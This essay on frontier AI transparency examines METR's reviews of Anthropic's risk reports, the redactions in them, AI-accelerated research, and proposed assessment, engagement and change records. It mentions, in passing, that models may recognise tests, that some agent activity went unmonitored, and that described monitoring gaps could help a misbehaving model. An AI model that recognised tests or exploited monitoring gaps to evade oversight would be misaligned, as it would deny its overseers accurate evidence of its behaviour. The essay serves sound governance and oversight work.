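Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It was persuaded by evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. Relying on the lack of such reports was reasonable in May, but it can't help a company decide whether to release a model, because customers haven't used the model yet. Anthropic reached the right conclusion in February, but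 did not publish a good enough reason for it.

Anthropic responded by planning changes. METR wrote an updated review covering the revisions it expected, and recommended the original review to readers who wanted its view of the report as first published.

The February section also shows how a developer can withhold evidence without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic did not ask the reviewers to comment on any specific redactions. Yet the section's argument relied substantially on non-public material: internal tests of research skill, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the staff survey. Anthropic summarised the results and withheld the rest, and METR did not review whether leaving this material out was appropriate. This kind of omission is harder to notice than a redaction, because a one-sentence summary of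 a survey may look complete to a reader who has never seen the questions.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported from the second Risk Report that, by August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's production software. The company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast.

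METR read the private version, which the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic wrote publicly that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

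That seems right, because "not yet by a factor of 2" is consistent with both 1.97 and 1.3, and a careful reader would have very different expectations about the next year depending on which figure was given. Anthropic had some reason for its wording, since it suspected that its estimate was too high. But secrecy can't explain the difference, because the words "just below two" could not have helped a rival build a better model.

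In its November review, METR rated the risk as low but thought that the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. These judgments are consistent because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger does. Cotra went further after reading METR's work and Anthropic's policy, writing that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

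#### What else the August report contained

Anthropic was more open about some other unwelcome facts. It disclosed in the report's fourth section that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on a large body of contractors' chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web covered the failure in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* and considered it the most serious thing in the report, but most press coverage led with the higher rating for misalignment.

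A disclosure that few people notice is still much better than none. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing a lot that it did not have to. He found the August report moderately reassuring, on the assumption that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Disclosing an embarrassing failure makes that assumption more plausible, but only someone with access to internal records can test it. The report is also 186 pages long by his count, nearly all of it meaningfully new, and few people outside the field will read that much every few months.

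Readers of Anthropic's case on misalignment can at least examine its argument claim by claim. Anthropic divided the case into eight numbered claims and listed its main limitations, including that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. One claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that shows up across most situations. Another is that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such misalignment.

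How much a reader learns from these claims depends on which probabilities the words stand for. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 80%, the chance that such misalignment exists and goes unchecked is 0.2% (0.01 × 0.2). If they mean 5% and 60%, the chance is 2% (0.05 × 0.4), ten times as high. Two people could therefore accept the argument and still disagree about whether Anthropic should continue.

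### What METR found in the autumn

METR's main assessment of research at Anthropic drew on much more than a risk report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers who could explain them from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, so it depended on Anthropic's records and staff.

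Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were only 1.3 times as fast or as much as 3 times. They subjectively estimated that AI's help with research accounted for roughly 80% of the increase, but Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share. Chan and Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the findings mattered because most information about the technology and its risks had come from the companies themselves.

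The evidence that METR could show in detail came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it only accounted for errors in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which may make the later rise look steeper than it was.

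In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, the average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, consistent with its criticism of the February survey. Research overall may also speed up by less than individual work does, because someone who can write an experiment in an hour may still wait a week for the chips to run it.

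The public would have struggled to reach METR's conclusion on its own. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of released models could reflect a single jump when Mythos came out, with no lasting change in pace. That explanation is no longer credible once METR includes the scores of internal models. Anthropic let METR publish those data points, which may be the most valuable part of the report.

The remaining uncertainty affects how often a developer needs to assess its models. In the starting case for the earlier formula for a safe assessment interval, the developer has a measured margin of ten points and models gain 14 points a year. If progress is 1.3 times as fast as that, the developer needs to assess its models every 4.3 months, and if it is three times as fast, every 1.3 months. Better evidence about where Anthropic falls in this range would help outsiders decide whether a risk report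 every three to six months is enough. METR had seen more of this evidence than it could publish.

### What Anthropic removed

METR stated at the top of its assessment that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the supporting evidence METR found most informative. METR quoted Anthropic as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they protected.

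METR reported that it had found no bottleneck or steep decline in returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The public therefore can't see how METR weighed possibilities such as a chip shortage, which could end the acceleration within months. For anyone trying to predict what will happen in 2027, the redacted analysis may matter more than the estimate of the current speed.

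Anthropic did not immediately answer the Associated Press's questions about the report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, later wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that he acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

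### A veto that Anthropic didn't use

Two weeks earlier, METR had published an unredacted review, though on terms that were in some ways worse. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic gave feedback, but did not change their conclusions.

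| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One section of the August Risk Report | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
| What METR saw | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | About eleven weeks of internal data, plus interviews with staff |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto the review or redact any of it | To redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

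The November assessment gave the public a smaller share of what METR knew, but the public probably learned more from it because METR knew much more. The larger share published in October does not mean that Anthropic was more open then. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight, which would have left them with less confidential information to reveal.

A veto can distort what the public sees even when every published sentence is true. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews of a company, three of them damaging, and the company vetoes two of those three. Only one of the eight published reviews is damaging, so the share of bad news falls from 30% to about 13%. METR was able to publish its harsh review in May, which is some evidence that Anthropic isn't doing this, but readers can't count reviews that never came out. A right to redact distorts the record less because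 the evaluator can still publish something. METR expected different terms for its later work, under the arrangement Anthropic announced in October.

### Are the redactions justified?

Developers give three main reasons for withholding evidence: misuse, security and competition. Misuse is the easiest to accept, since most readers would lose little if a report left out which step in making a virus a model had helped with. Security is similar, because describing the exact gaps in a company's monitoring would help a thief, or a misbehaving model that read the description. The public should still learn that the gaps existed and whether the company closed them.

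Anthropic gave a different reason in November, which was about competition. The selfish version of this argument is that Anthropic has spent a great deal of money learning how to train models quickly and doesn't want to give the results away. The public-spirited version is that if faster AI research is itself dangerous, as METR's assessment suggests it may be, publishing a guide to what made Anthropic faster would increase the danger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive.

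The public-spirited argument for redaction is a good one, but outsiders can't tell how much it influences what Anthropic redacts. Redactions that protect the world from faster rivals also protect Anthropic's lead over them, so a company that cared only about its lead would redact the same lines and could give the same reason.

Cotra (2026) makes the opposing case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She writes in a personal capacity, though as a METR employee she has a professional interest in the question. She argues that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is so immature that a general verdict from an evaluator isn't worth much. She thinks outsiders should have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions.

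She gives three reasons for publishing the evidence. Companies mostly learn about each other's safety work through public documents, because private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from faster AI development, can't contribute to safety standards if they don't know what companies do. Published evidence also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing friendly ones.

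Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. She helped investigate OpenAI's models after the break-in at Hugging Face, and that team published its methods but not its prompts or code. She thought a careful reader of the report could still interpret the events about as well as she could. Readers of the November assessment, which came six weeks after her essay, were not in that position. METR itself wrote, as Brinsa quotes it, that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

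Anthropic's answer is that evaluators can examine the evidence on the public's behalf. It gives them deep access and has them "share evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. In November, the conclusions were published but most of the best evidence was redacted, so Anthropic only partly followed this approach. The redactions mattered more because, according to METR, much of what was removed had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. One competent team can interpret clear evidence for everyone, but a second or third team would be most likely to notice something new when the evidence is ambiguous.

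Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have happened without them, and he also wants Congress to demand the full version. He seems right to accept them on that condition. A redacted assessment that includes internal data is far better than an unredacted one that doesn't, and a company that expected to lose all control over its training secrets would probably not have given METR access. This justifies some redactions, but it doesn't show that Anthropic needed to remove this much, which only people who have read the missing parts can judge.

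### Reading a redaction statement

Most readers will never see the missing parts, so they benefit from knowing how to use the statements that describe them. METR has published several kinds.

| What the evaluator states | What a reader can infer | What the reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The company removed nothing (October review) | The text gives the evaluator's full opinion | Whether the company vetoed other reviews, and how much the evaluator saw |
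| The company removed material, but nothing important to the conclusions (METR's report on four companies) | The evaluator thinks the visible evidence is enough, so a reader who finds it weak has good reason to doubt the conclusion | Whether someone else would have found the missing parts important |
| The company removed most of the best evidence (November assessment) | The conclusion rests on more than the reader can see, so finding a hole in the public argument doesn't refute it | Whether the reader would have interpreted the missing evidence in the same way |
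| No statement | Very little | Whether anything is missing |

These statements are more useful when they list what was left out. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, METR staff member Lucas Sato answered a question about redactions by listing them: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. He added that none of the redactions had affected the conclusions. A reader interested in the model's reasoning now knows that longer extracts exist and can ask OpenAI for them.

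Sometimes a reader can also infer roughly how the redacted evidence affected the conclusion. In November, METR's public analysis of benchmark scores gave a speedup of about 1.9, with alternatives from 1.1 to 2.9. Its overall judgement, which also took account of the redacted evidence, was about 2, and it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. The redacted evidence therefore seems to have barely changed the central estimate and made it a little less likely that Anthropic had hardly sped up at all. This inference is rough because the first range comes from different statistical assumptions and the second from the team's opinion.

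Readers can make this inference only because METR was able to mention the redactions. It had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Without that right, METR could have published the same benchmark analysis and conclusion, and readers would have assumed that the conclusion rested entirely on that analysis.

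## What should a report contain so that a reader can judge?

Readers could judge a frontier developer much better if it published three records, covering its assessments, its dealings with outsiders, and what it missed, changed or removed. Existing standards cover many of these details. But STREAM, a standard for reporting AI test results, has no field for how often a developer tests, and the main standards for reporting on consultation leave most of the useful public detail optional.

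### Reporting test results

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* how a developer should report its chemical and biological tests in a system card. They revised the standard after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks, but doesn't fully cover red-teaming or studies of how much a model helps people with a difficult task.

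| Group of criteria | Number | Examples of what the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and route to harm that the test concerns, and the score that would rule a dangerous ability in or out |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, who wrote the answer key, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and computing limits |
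| Performance | 3 | Average and best scores, margins of error, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, any disagreements, and the time between results and release |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. A multiple-choice test with human scores for comparison has to meet 15, and the five on interpretation apply once to the whole document. A developer gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. McCaslin and colleagues give half points to recognise honest effort, but they consider anything less than full marks insufficient for independent scrutiny.

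The criterion on thresholds shows why this detail is useful. In one of the paper's invented examples, a developer decides before testing that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would lead to more tests. Without a stated threshold, a reader can't tell whether a score of 55% is reassuring. A developer that sets the threshold after seeing the score can always choose one just above it.

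Readers also need to know which version of the model the developer tested. On two chemical and biological tests, one OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the training that removed its refusals had also made it less capable. Testing only the unrestricted version can therefore understate the danger.

Developers already have much of this information. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three system cards from spring 2025 with STREAM, notes that several companies share many details of their tests with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. These companies would only need to publish those details.

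STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could satisfy every criterion with a badly designed test, as long as it described the test well enough for others to see the flaws. It could also publish a fully compliant model card in January and not test the model again that year. And STREAM has no criteria for consulting the people a model might harm.

Researchers have paid less attention to these gaps than to testing itself. To keep their review of open problems in frontier AI risk management manageable, Ziosi and colleagues left out consultation, monitoring and reporting. They warn that an area with few listed problems is not necessarily in good shape.

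### Reporting on consultation

Companies in other industries have had a standard for stakeholder engagement since 2005, when AccountAbility published the first edition of its *AA1000 Stakeholder Engagement Standard*. The second edition (2015) requires companies that follow it to document each engagement and its outcomes. It recommends recording the purpose, methods and time frame, any proposals and recommendations, and "who participated and who did not". Absences are easy to overlook, but if a developer invites ten water engineers and only the two who buy its software attend, a list of attendees would not show that eight others were invited.

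The company must then write a plan that responds to every proposal and send it to the participants. It should give reasons for its decisions, even when it rejects a proposal. Requiring a response to every proposal would prevent a developer from answering only the easy ones.

The rules for public reporting are much weaker. The company must publish something about its engagement, but AccountAbility only suggests what the report "may include", such as the groups involved, how often the company met them, their main concerns and how the company responded. A company could therefore comply by publishing one vague paragraph, even if its private record is excellent.

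The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) standards, which companies use for sustainability reports, have a similar gap. According to the advocacy organisation Accountability Counsel, companies must describe how they approach meaningful engagement. In its guidance, GRI (2021) lists other things a company "can" report, including how often it engages, what resources it commits, and how people's feedback influences its decisions. These optional items matter most to a reader who wants to know whether a consultation had any effect.

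The World Benchmarking Alliance's *NAT.A03.ED Stakeholder Engagement Outcomes*, a measure for scoring companies, comes closer to what a reader needs because it requires a company to disclose specific outcomes of that year's engagement with stakeholders.

These standards also need some adapting for AI. AccountAbility defines stakeholders as groups that affect a company's activities or could be affected by them, and knowing about the company isn't enough to qualify. A virologist who reviews a weapons test might not count, so a developer that followed the standard could leave its expert advisers out of the record.

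### Quarterly reports from embedded evaluators

Charnock and colleagues propose more specific rules for evaluators who work inside a developer. They compare four levels of publication: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. If only a statement is published, readers may take the company's participation as evidence that its practices are adequate. A summary gives the findings and limitations, but the company and the evaluators may disagree about what belongs in it. For example, a company might want to omit a near miss because it caused no harm, even if it revealed a serious weakness.

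They therefore recommend detailed reports at least once a quarter that include the evidence behind each finding, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer would have a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions. The evaluators would keep control of the text and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions.

The developer's published response would include a timetable for the recommendations it adopts and its reasons for declining the others. Later updates would report its progress, and the evaluators could check whether the fixes worked.

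Existing reports do not fully meet this standard. In its report on four companies, METR removed some supporting context without marking every removal. The team that investigated OpenAI's models last summer worked under terms that let OpenAI redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement.

Quarterly reporting is sensible because California receives summaries of internal-use risk every quarter by default. But the proposal covers only what embedded evaluators examine. A developer that hosts no such evaluators would have nothing to publish, and one that hosts them only to review its monitoring would not have to say when it last tested for biological risks.

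### The assessment record

A developer could fill these gaps with one short entry for every assessment, including assessments of models that only staff use. It could refer to unreleased models by code name. In the tables below, "synthesis" marks anything that goes beyond the standards above.

| Field | What the developer records | Why a reader needs it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | When testing began and ended, when the developer reached its conclusion, and when staff and customers first used the model | To see whether the assessment came in time | Partly STREAM (time between results and release); the date of first internal use is synthesis |
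| Checkpoint | The version tested, and how it differs from the one in use | An earlier version may be weaker | STREAM |
| Trigger | The date, amount of compute, stage or event that required the assessment | To predict the next assessment and notice if it doesn't happen | Synthesis |
| Scope | The risks, tools and safeguards covered, and those left out | Finding no danger means little for a risk nobody tested | STREAM; the list of untested risks is synthesis |
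| Elicitation effort | Methods, tools, computing limits and hours of work | A low score may reflect a weak attempt | STREAM |
| Assessor | Who ran the tests, who judged the risk, and who employs them | To see whether anyone independent took part | Mostly synthesis; STREAM covers those who write and grade the tests |
| Result | Scores with margins of error, the risk rating, and what would have changed it | To check whether the rating follows from the evidence | STREAM |
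| Decision | What the developer did, which options it rejected and why, who approved it, and who disagreed | To see whether the assessment affected anything | STREAM and Barrett and colleagues |

The date of first internal use is the most valuable addition, because outsiders can usually see only the release date.

The decision field should list the options the developer considered and the reasons for its choice, as Barrett and colleagues recommend. A phrase such as "released with appropriate safeguards" is not enough. If the report says that the company rejected a two-month delay because a new filter had passed its tests, a reader can ask how good those tests were. "No change" is a legitimate entry, but if twenty assessments in a row changed nothing, readers might reasonably ask what result would lead the developer to change its plans.

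Developers should report disagreements in the same field. In another of STREAM's invented examples, three of the eight people on a safety team object to the risk rating for different reasons. An outside panel supports the rating by two votes to one, and the company's leaders keep it but bring the next assessment forward. A reader learns far more from this account than from the rating alone, and the developer needs only a few sentences to write it.

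### The engagement record

This record would have a separate entry for each engagement, whether the developer hired a virologist for an afternoon or convened a panel of citizens for a week. The fields in each entry would let a reader apply the six tests of meaningful engagement, from timing to reply.

| Field | What the developer records | Why a reader needs it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The people or groups who took part, and those who declined or whom nobody invited | Missing groups may have the most to lose | AccountAbility |
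| How chosen | Who selected them, and by what method | A company can choose people it expects to agree with it | Mostly synthesis; GRI suggests explaining the use of representatives |
| When | The dates, and which decisions were still open | Advice after a decision can't affect it | AccountAbility for dates; the open decisions are synthesis |
| Information given | The documents, models and staff they could use, and any requests the developer refused | People can't find what they can't see | Charnock and colleagues for evaluators; GRI as an option for others |
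| Payment | How much, who paid, and whether it depended on the findings | To judge conflicts of interest, and who could afford to take part | Mostly synthesis; Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to disclose conflicts |
| Right to publish | What participants may say, and who can edit or stop it | Silence may mean agreement or a confidentiality clause | Charnock and colleagues for evaluators; synthesis for others |
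| Advice | Each recommendation, as far as possible in the participants' words | A company's summary may soften it | AccountAbility; the use of participants' own words is partly synthesis |
| Response | Whether the developer accepted each recommendation, and why | To notice the ones it ignored | AccountAbility and Charnock and colleagues |
| Effect | What the developer later changed | An accepted recommendation may never lead to action | World Benchmarking Alliance; GRI as an option |

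A report needs separate fields for the developer's response to a recommendation and the recommendation's effect, because the effect comes later. In March a developer might accept a recommendation to monitor all its internal agents. By June it might have finished the work, covered half the agents or given up. If it reported only its response, readers couldn't tell which of these had happened.

The reader mainly needs to know whether someone could lose money by giving an unwelcome answer. Payment itself isn't a sign of corruption, since an expert who reviews a long report deserves a fee.

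A developer may need to withhold some names, especially those of members of the public and weapons experts, and could give their qualifications, employer or community instead. For outside evaluators, it could link to a statement of terms under AEF-1, which would cover much of the table.

### The change record

Most developers would find this record the hardest to publish, because it would consist largely of their own lapses and retreats.

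| Field | What the developer records | Why a reader needs it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed or late assessments | The due date, the actual date, the reason, and what protected people in the meantime | Outsiders can't notice a missed deadline inside the company | Synthesis |
| Revised commitments | The old and new wording, the date and the reason | To tell a sensible correction from a retreat | Californian law for major changes to a framework; synthesis for smaller promises |
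| Redactions | What kind of information the developer removed, roughly how much, why, whether it affects the conclusion, and who has seen the full version | To judge how far the visible evidence supports the conclusion | Charnock and colleagues on whether it matters to the conclusion; STREAM on outside confirmation; the amount is synthesis |

A developer should publish an entry for a late assessment soon after the deadline passes. If it waits for its next risk report, the public may learn of the delay only after the model has been in use for months. California gives large developers 30 days to publish a major change to their frameworks, and the same limit would work here.

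When a developer redacts part of a report, the most useful thing it can disclose is who has seen the full version. Under STREAM, a developer can leave out a sensitive detail without losing marks if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms the relevant point in the system card. Readers then don't have to rely on the company's word alone, but this works only if the outside body understands the material and is free to withhold confirmation.

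### A fictional year

Suppose a developer called Larkspur completes full assessments on days 0, 150 and 365. It also makes five major changes to its models and, with one exception, runs a shorter assessment of each change before staff use it.

| Day | Event | Assessed before internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full assessment | |
| 40 | The main model gets web access | Yes |
| 95 | The model can spend much longer on each task | Yes |
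| 150 | Full assessment | |
| 180 | A new coding model | Yes |
| 215 | Coding agents gain permission to change shared software | Yes |
| 240 | A new model, Larkspur's strongest, starts doing research | No |
| 365 | Full assessment, the first to cover the new model | |

During the year, outsiders make 12 recommendations. Larkspur adopts seven, rejects three with reasons and leaves two unanswered.

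| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Longest gap between full assessments | 365 − 150 | 215 days |
| Major changes assessed before internal use | 4 ÷ 5 | 80% |
| Recommendations adopted | 7 ÷ 12 | 58% |
| Recommendations answered | (7 + 3) ÷ 12 | 83% |

If Larkspur had promised a full assessment every six months, a reader could conclude from its longest gap that it broke the promise by about a month. A reader who saw only the average gap of 182.5 days, almost exactly half a year, would miss this, so a developer should report the longest gap.

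The gap matters even if Larkspur made no promise. In the starting case for the safe-interval formula, the developer has eight points of usable margin and its models gain 14 points a year. In 215 days they would gain about 8.2 points (14 × 215 ÷ 365). With those figures, Larkspur would have used up its margin before the next full assessment and had no time left to respond. The shorter assessments might have detected this, but none of them covered the strongest model.

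The 80% figure has the same problem because it gives each change equal weight, although a new research agent may carry very different risks from web access for a weak model. Staff relied on the unassessed new model for the 125 days after day 240. If it did 90% of Larkspur's automated research in that time, the company had assessed the models behind only 10% of that work.

Larkspur also decides what counts as a major change. It could raise its coverage to nine out of ten, without making anyone safer, by adding five trivial updates to the list and running a quick test on each. So a reader needs the list of changes as well as the percentage, and the developer should define "major" before the year begins.

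The figures for recommendations can mislead in the same way. Suppose five of the seven that Larkspur adopted were corrections to the wording of a system card, while the two it left unanswered were both to keep the new model away from its research systems until outsiders had tested the monitoring. Larkspur could then report an adoption rate of 58% despite having ignored the most important advice. The AA1000 standard would have required Larkspur to reply to those advisers whether or not it agreed with them.

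A higher adoption rate isn't necessarily better. Another developer might adopt all 12 recommendations it received because it chose friendly advisers who asked for little. Larkspur's three rejections could be better evidence of serious engagement, if its reasons are good. Readers can use the counts to decide which entries to check, but they need to read those entries to judge whether there is a problem.

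The complete records would let a reader ask why Larkspur's strongest model went into use without an assessment, who approved that, and why two recommendations got no answer. From the statement "we test regularly and consult external experts" alone, nobody outside Larkspur would have known to ask these questions. The records still wouldn't show whether Larkspur's models were dangerous.

### Cost, secrecy and lawsuits

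Reporting may be less work than small developers fear. Larkspur would have seven assessment entries for the year, three full and four short, with 56 fields in total. Many of the fields need only a date, a name or a sentence. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own, more detailed criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough. They also provide a three-page template that might save developers time. Most of the work is in doing the assessment, and a developer that can't fill in the fields afterwards probably didn't do the assessment very carefully.

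Replying to advice and having lawyers check each entry would take longer, and this would burden a company with 30 staff more than Anthropic. Developers whose models are well behind the frontier should therefore be asked for less. Under STREAM, such a developer can put its results in context by comparing them with those of a more capable model, without paying for a trial with human experts. If it could publish only four fields, the best would be the date, the checkpoint, the decision and the developer's response to advice.

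Security is a stronger reason to withhold some details. An attacker could use a list of untested risks to decide where to look, and training dates and computing limits might help competitors. But most of the fields carry much less risk. An attacker would probably gain little from knowing that an assessment was three weeks late or that a company paid its advisers.

Developers can deal with the rest by writing a short version for the public and a fuller one, with the sensitive details, for a regulator or another trusted body. Barrett and colleagues accept that developers may leave security weaknesses out of public documents, especially if auditors can see them. The European AI Office already receives much more than the public does. A private version is a poor substitute for publication if the regulator has no time to read it, so developers should at least state in the public version who received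 the full one and when.

Lawyers may object that the records would help anyone who sues the developer. If a developer rejects a recommendation and the harm it was meant to prevent then occurs, the record of that decision could become the most important document in the case. Some companies might respond by asking advisers to put less in writing, which would make the record less honest and the advice less useful.

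*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that good documentation lowers the legal exposure of responsible developers. It cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. Records can show that a company took a danger seriously and had reasons for what it did.

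In 1932, an American court held that the owner of a tugboat without a working radio receiver had breached its duty of care. Many other tugs had none either, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. A developer therefore can't rely on the defence that its rivals kept no records or ignored the same risk. If a cheap precaution was available, a court may ask why the company didn't take it.

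This answer is only partial, because the evidence comes from another industry and applies more to careful companies than to careless ones. A company that ignored good advice would be worse off for having recorded it, but that is a poor reason to let it keep the advice secret. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to hide small lapses by waiving or lowering the penalty for a late assessment if the developer reports it promptly. They should not extend this protection to any harm that follows.

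### Do records make models safer?

Any set of fields can become a box-filling exercise, so AI developers shouldn't expect a template to solve the problem. AccountAbility has published engagement standards since 2005, yet *New and Improved*, its page about the next edition of its standard, describes engagement as "often performative, not impactful". AccountAbility (2026) consulted on a draft of that edition in June and planned to publish it in the last quarter of the year.

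Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011 provides a more serious warning. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that critical safety problems persisted there despite formal compliance, and that the system encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge". The operators already had plenty of procedures, and more paperwork would not have helped.

Specific questions make empty answers harder to write. McCaslin and colleagues dropped criteria that had no clear value to an outside reader and made vague ones more specific. They replaced "Does it describe how the test was developed?" with questions about who wrote the test and whether anyone had independently checked the answer key. The same approach suits the three records. For example, "Which decisions were still open?" is harder to answer vaguely than "Was the consultation timely?"

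Regulators should also avoid setting targets for the counts. Requiring a 70% adoption rate would reward developers for seeking trivial advice, and requiring 90% coverage would reward them for listing trivial changes. It is safer to require developers to answer every recommendation, because they can comply by explaining why they disagree.

A more fundamental objection is that filling in a record doesn't make a model less dangerous. When METR found a fault at Anthropic that left some activity by the company's agents unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. The investigation and the repair reduced the risk, and the report came later.

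But some faults have less obvious remedies, and some companies will be slower to act. A public record makes a problem harder to ignore, because journalists, customers and regulators can see that it hasn't been fixed. It can also help other developers look for the same fault. These effects are indirect, and nobody has measured them for AI. A developer that had to choose between another month of good testing and a month of polishing its records should choose the testing.

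The records could also be false. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A dishonest developer could enter a false date as easily as publish a vague sentence, but a date is specific enough for someone with access to the company's systems to check.

Internal auditors could do much of this checking. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes staff who examine a company's controls and report directly to its board. An auditor could compare the date in an entry with the server logs, or ask an adviser whether the record of her recommendation is accurate. If one entry in ten is wrong, an auditor who checks 20 at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.9²⁰).

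Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits, which cover how a company makes and oversees decisions, as cheaper and less disruptive than audits of the models themselves. Checking the three records would mostly be governance auditing. The checks should happen more than once a year because, by their account, major models appear about every 110 days, and an annual audit could miss three releases in a row. A quarterly check of a small sample, with a fuller review each year, would be better.

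Internal auditors work for the company, which limits how much the public should rely on them. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists. The company then keeps control over its most sensitive information, and the team includes people whose careers don't depend on the company. The head of audit should be able to report a false entry directly to the board without asking the manager who wrote it.
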